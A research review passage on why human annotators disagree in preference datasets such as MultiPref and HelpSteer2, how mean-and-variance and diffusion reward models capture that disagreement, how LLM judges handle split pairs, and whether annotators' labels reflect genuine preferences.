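Zhang and colleagues read 100 pairs from each dataset on which annotators disagreed, and listed ten causes of disagreement in four classes. A disagreement can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Request has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
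| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements, broken output and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

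Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement. For example, annotators disagreed over two responses to "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Unclear tasks caused about a fifth of the disagreements. When asked to "Pretend you are a postgresql server," one response described itself as a database server, while the other imitated the server's command prompt. Clarifying questions are meant to prevent this kind of disagreement.

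MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's Harmless dataset, which probably explains why it has so many more disagreements over refusals. Zhang and colleagues concluded that more than 75% of disagreements reflect factors such as taste or an unclear request. Developers who keep only the majority's choice instead assume that dissenting labels are mistakes.

This conclusion depends on the researchers' own reading of the pairs. Three of them separately labeled 50 further pairs from each dataset. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, under a strict measure that counted labels as matching only if they gave the same full set of causes. The researchers labeled only pairs on which annotators disagreed. Most pairs of chatbot responses differ somewhat in length or layout, so it would help to know how often the same differences occur where annotators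 agree.

### What a single score hides

Ideally, a Bradley–Terry reward model would give each response about a 50% chance of being preferred when people are evenly split. Zhang and colleagues trained such models from Llama 3 8B and tested them on 500 pairs from each dataset. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels gave its favored response an average 79% chance of being preferred when annotators agreed and 80% when they were split. The average was 66% for pairs that most annotators called a tie.

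Majority voting explains part of this, since a three-to-one vote and a unanimous one produce the same label. But training on every individual label did not solve the problem. The model became less confident in general, averaging 67% confidence on pairs where annotators agreed, and it still could not identify the pairs where they split.

On HelpSteer2, the result was milder for a second type of model, which predicts the 1-to-5 scores directly. When this model was trained on combined labels, the average gap between its scores for two responses was 1.57 points for pairs where annotators agreed, 1.22 for pairs where they split and 0.86 for ties. Disagreement narrowed the gap, but by less than half as much as a tie did.

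Zhang and colleagues worry that a language model trained on these scores will learn to serve one point of view, because it is rewarded as much for siding with one group on a divisive request as for giving a response that everyone prefers.

### Predicting a mean and a spread

Their remedy is a reward model that predicts two numbers for each response: a mean μ, which reflects how good people find it on average, and a standard deviation σ, which reflects how much they differ. The difference between the rewards of responses A and B then follows a normal distribution:

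r_A − r_B ~ N(μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

The correlation ρ accounts for people's tendency to rate similar responses alike. It is based on the share of annotators who called the pair a tie and is used only in training. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything beyond that as a significant one. Training minimizes the gap between the predicted shares of these labels and the shares the annotators gave.

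Suppose A's mean is 0.5 higher than B's and the correlation is zero. The model predicts these labels for two different spreads:

| Label | Both standard deviations are 1 | Both are 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 24% | near 0% |
| A slightly better | 26% | 50% |
| Tie | 26% | 50% |
| B slightly better | 16% | near 0% |
| B significantly better | 8% | near 0% |

In the first case, about a third of people feel strongly, and they don't all favor the same response. In the second, hardly anyone feels strongly. A model with a single score per response would have the same gap of 0.5 in both cases.

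To find split pairs, Zhang and colleagues computed |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B), where λ is a constant tuned on separate data. A low value means the spreads, σ_A and σ_B, are large compared with the gap between μ_A and μ_B. For HelpSteer2, they also trained a classifier to predict the probability of each score from 1 to 5, and used the joint probability of a 1 and a 5 to measure how divisive a response is. The table shows how often each model preferred the same response as an annotator, and its AUROC for detecting significant splits.

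| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Earlier mean-and-variance model | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| New mean-and-variance model | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

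The earlier model, a 2023 design by Siththaranjan and colleagues, ignores ties and the strength of each preference. Using that information improved both accuracy and the detection of splits between annotators. The new model also matched Bradley–Terry's accuracy while detecting these splits.

The best AUROC for detecting split pairs is 0.648, meaning that a random split pair ranks above a random other pair only about two times in three. Zhang and colleagues suggest such a model as a cheaper alternative to having several people label every pair, but at this AUROC it would miss many splits and flag many pairs that people agree on.

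The standard models, including two with 27 and 70 billion parameters, scored between 0.400 and 0.494. A score below 0.5 means that gaps tended to be larger on split pairs than on others, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues expected. Reversing the ranking that scored 0.400 would give 0.600, close to the new method's 0.615, so the large models' scores may still contain some information about disagreement.

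In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that votes for one response over another cannot determine both the mean and the spread of the scores in this kind of model. If response A's mean score is 0.5 higher than response B's and both standard deviations are 1, the model predicts that 64% of people will prefer A. It makes the same prediction if the gap is 5 and the standard deviations are 10. They add two labels per response, which record whether it clears a low and a high bar for quality. If 84% of people would put a response above the low bar and 50% above the high one, and the bars are one point apart, the standard deviation must be 1 and the mean must be at the high bar.

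The proof does not apply directly to the model from *Diverging Preferences*, because that model's fixed cut-offs for ties and significant preferences already set the scale. Fang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. However, they took the extra labels from other reward models and from language models, so the votes were still the only source of human disagreement.

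The normal distribution is limiting because it has only one peak. If half of the annotators love a response and half hate it, the model's most likely reward is a middling one that nobody would give. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) use a network that starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a reward. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of rewards that can have any shape, including two separate peaks. They compared the results with repeated human ratings and found that the peaks became more distinct as people disagreed more.

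### Language models as judges

Developers also use language models as judges to compare chatbots, which raises the same problem in evaluation. On MultiPref, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 73.8% of pairs where annotators disagreed, about the same as where they agreed (73.1%) and well above the rate for ties (42.6%). The pattern was less clear on HelpSteer2, where the judge picked a winner in 57.3% of pairs with disagreement, 64.6% with agreement and 51.9% of ties. The rate was 65.0% for HelpSteer2 pairs where annotators significantly preferred opposite responses.

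The judge can reasonably name a winner when annotators are split, because even a split vote can have a majority. The greater concern is that it tends to pick the same kind of response each time. When annotators were split between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the compliant one won 68.4% of the time and lost 18.4%. Between two refusals, one that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 76.7% of the time, and one that plainly stated it could not comply lost 70.7%. On ambiguous requests from another dataset, responses that covered several interpretations scored 8.48 out of 10 on average, while clarifying questions scored 6.94.

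Zhang and colleagues used their classifier to search for divisive prompts in the WildBench benchmark. They averaged its results over responses from five leading models and read the 50 most divisive prompts, the top 5%. For 21 of these, WildBench's judge compared a compliant response with a refusal, and it preferred the compliant one every time. Another eight prompts were ambiguous. A model asked for clarification on six of those, and its response lost in five. Six comparisons are too few to give a reliable rate, but the result is consistent with the lower scores for clarifying questions.

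Zhang's published views on alignment come from joint papers like this one, so they are equally his co-authors' views. In their plain-language summary for the conference, Zhang and colleagues warn that standard methods encourage models to prefer one response decisively even when users disagree. In the paper, they recommend that developers identify divisive examples during training and either remove them or treat them separately. They also recommend that benchmarks of general ability rely on cases where people agree, so that a model is not penalized for a consistent policy such as refusing whenever anyone might object.

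Both steps would make scores fairer, but neither determines how a model should respond to a divisive request. Removing those requests also leaves fewer tests of pluralistic alignment. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and call for judges that can give more than a yes-or-no verdict on them.

### Averaging a judge's scores

A language model that scores a response 7 out of 9 has also assigned probabilities to the other scores, and most evaluations discard them. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether those probabilities are useful. Suppose a judge gives response A a 55% chance of a 7 and a 45% chance of an 8, and response B a 90% chance of a 7 and a 10% chance of a 6. The most likely score is 7 for both, so they tie. Comparing their average scores instead favors A, 7.45 to 6.9.

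The average score matched human preferences more often than the most likely score did in 92 of 120 comparisons. When judges scored one response at a time without first writing an explanation, using the average raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the improvement came from breaking ties.

Asking the judge to reason before scoring made the average less accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons that used numerical scores. Victor Wang and colleagues attribute this to a loss of uncertainty, because the judge's score then follows from the one line of argument it has written out. For GPT-4o, reasoning reduced the typical spread of scores by more than half. Smaller models still needed to reason when choosing directly between two responses.

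The spread of a judge's scores was at most weakly correlated with human disagreement. On MT-Bench, the correlation was no higher than 0.27. On HelpSteer2, GPT-4o's reached 0.36 for ratings of correctness but was close to zero for complexity and verbosity, and a further test with HelpSteer2's preference labels found no correlation. Averaging makes a judge more accurate, but the spread of its scores does not reliably show where people will disagree. Models trained on individual labels are therefore still needed, even though using the spread would be more convenient because it requires no training.

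### Are the labels preferences at all?

All of this work assumes that an annotator's label expresses a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, dispute that. (This is Eun Cheol Choi, not Zhang's adviser.) ICML 2026 selected the paper by Ghafouri and colleagues as a spotlight. They draw on decades of survey research, which found that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and divide annotators' responses into four types:

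- **Non-attitudes**, where the annotator has no preference and answers because the task requires it.
- **Constructed preferences**, which the annotator forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant at that moment.
- **Measurement artifacts**, such as a misread response or a confusing instruction.
- **Genuine preferences**, which stay reasonably stable when the question comes up again.

Their evidence comes from people who rated the same thing more than once. In PRISM, a collection of rated conversations, one annotator gave the same exchange ("Hello" and a friendly reply) scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which one person's ratings of the same content differed by at least 15 points, and classed 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one annotator gave 100 to a request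 for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

The less consistent annotators in PluriHarms rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average, so their inconsistencies do not simply average out. Removing these annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

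The objection applies to *Diverging Preferences* because a split between annotators looks the same whether they hold firm opposing views or answered almost at random. The paper's list of causes of disagreement partly answers the objection. Ghafouri and colleagues say non-attitudes arise when the content, such as "Hello", gives people no plausible basis for a preference. A choice between 356 words and 53, or between a refusal and a full answer, does give them a basis. The 57% figure describes cases selected for being inconsistent, not annotators' labels in general. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that comparing two concrete responses can be easier than giving an abstract rating.

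The list is much weaker evidence against constructed preferences. An annotator might favor the short answer about necklaces today and the long one tomorrow, and verbosity would correctly describe the cause both times. The list also cannot separate different tastes from different understandings of the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another to mean practical. Different tastes would call for models that adapt to the user, and different understandings for clearer instructions to annotators. The evidence gives the least support to the idea that annotators disagree sensibly. Zhang and colleagues presented an earlier version of the paper at NeurIPS in 2024 with the subtitle "Why do Annotators Sensibly Disagree?", but the final title drops "sensibly".

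Other researchers have interpreted the same data more in line with the old assumption. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) treats disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 as a difference in annotators' reliability, and its reliability scores average 0.646 and 0.617, respectively. The lowest scores in MultiPref belonged mainly to people who had labeled very few pairs. The method would presumably also give a low score to an annotator with unusual but consistent tastes, so the scores do not show who was careless.

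In the ICML 2026 position paper *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that pooled comparisons cannot reveal which groups hold which preferences, however many comparisons are collected. If 60% of votes favor response A, it may be that 60% of annotators always choose A and the rest never do, or that every annotator chooses A 60% of the time. To tell these cases apart, researchers need the same people to judge the same pairs more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used preference datasets rarely include such repeats.
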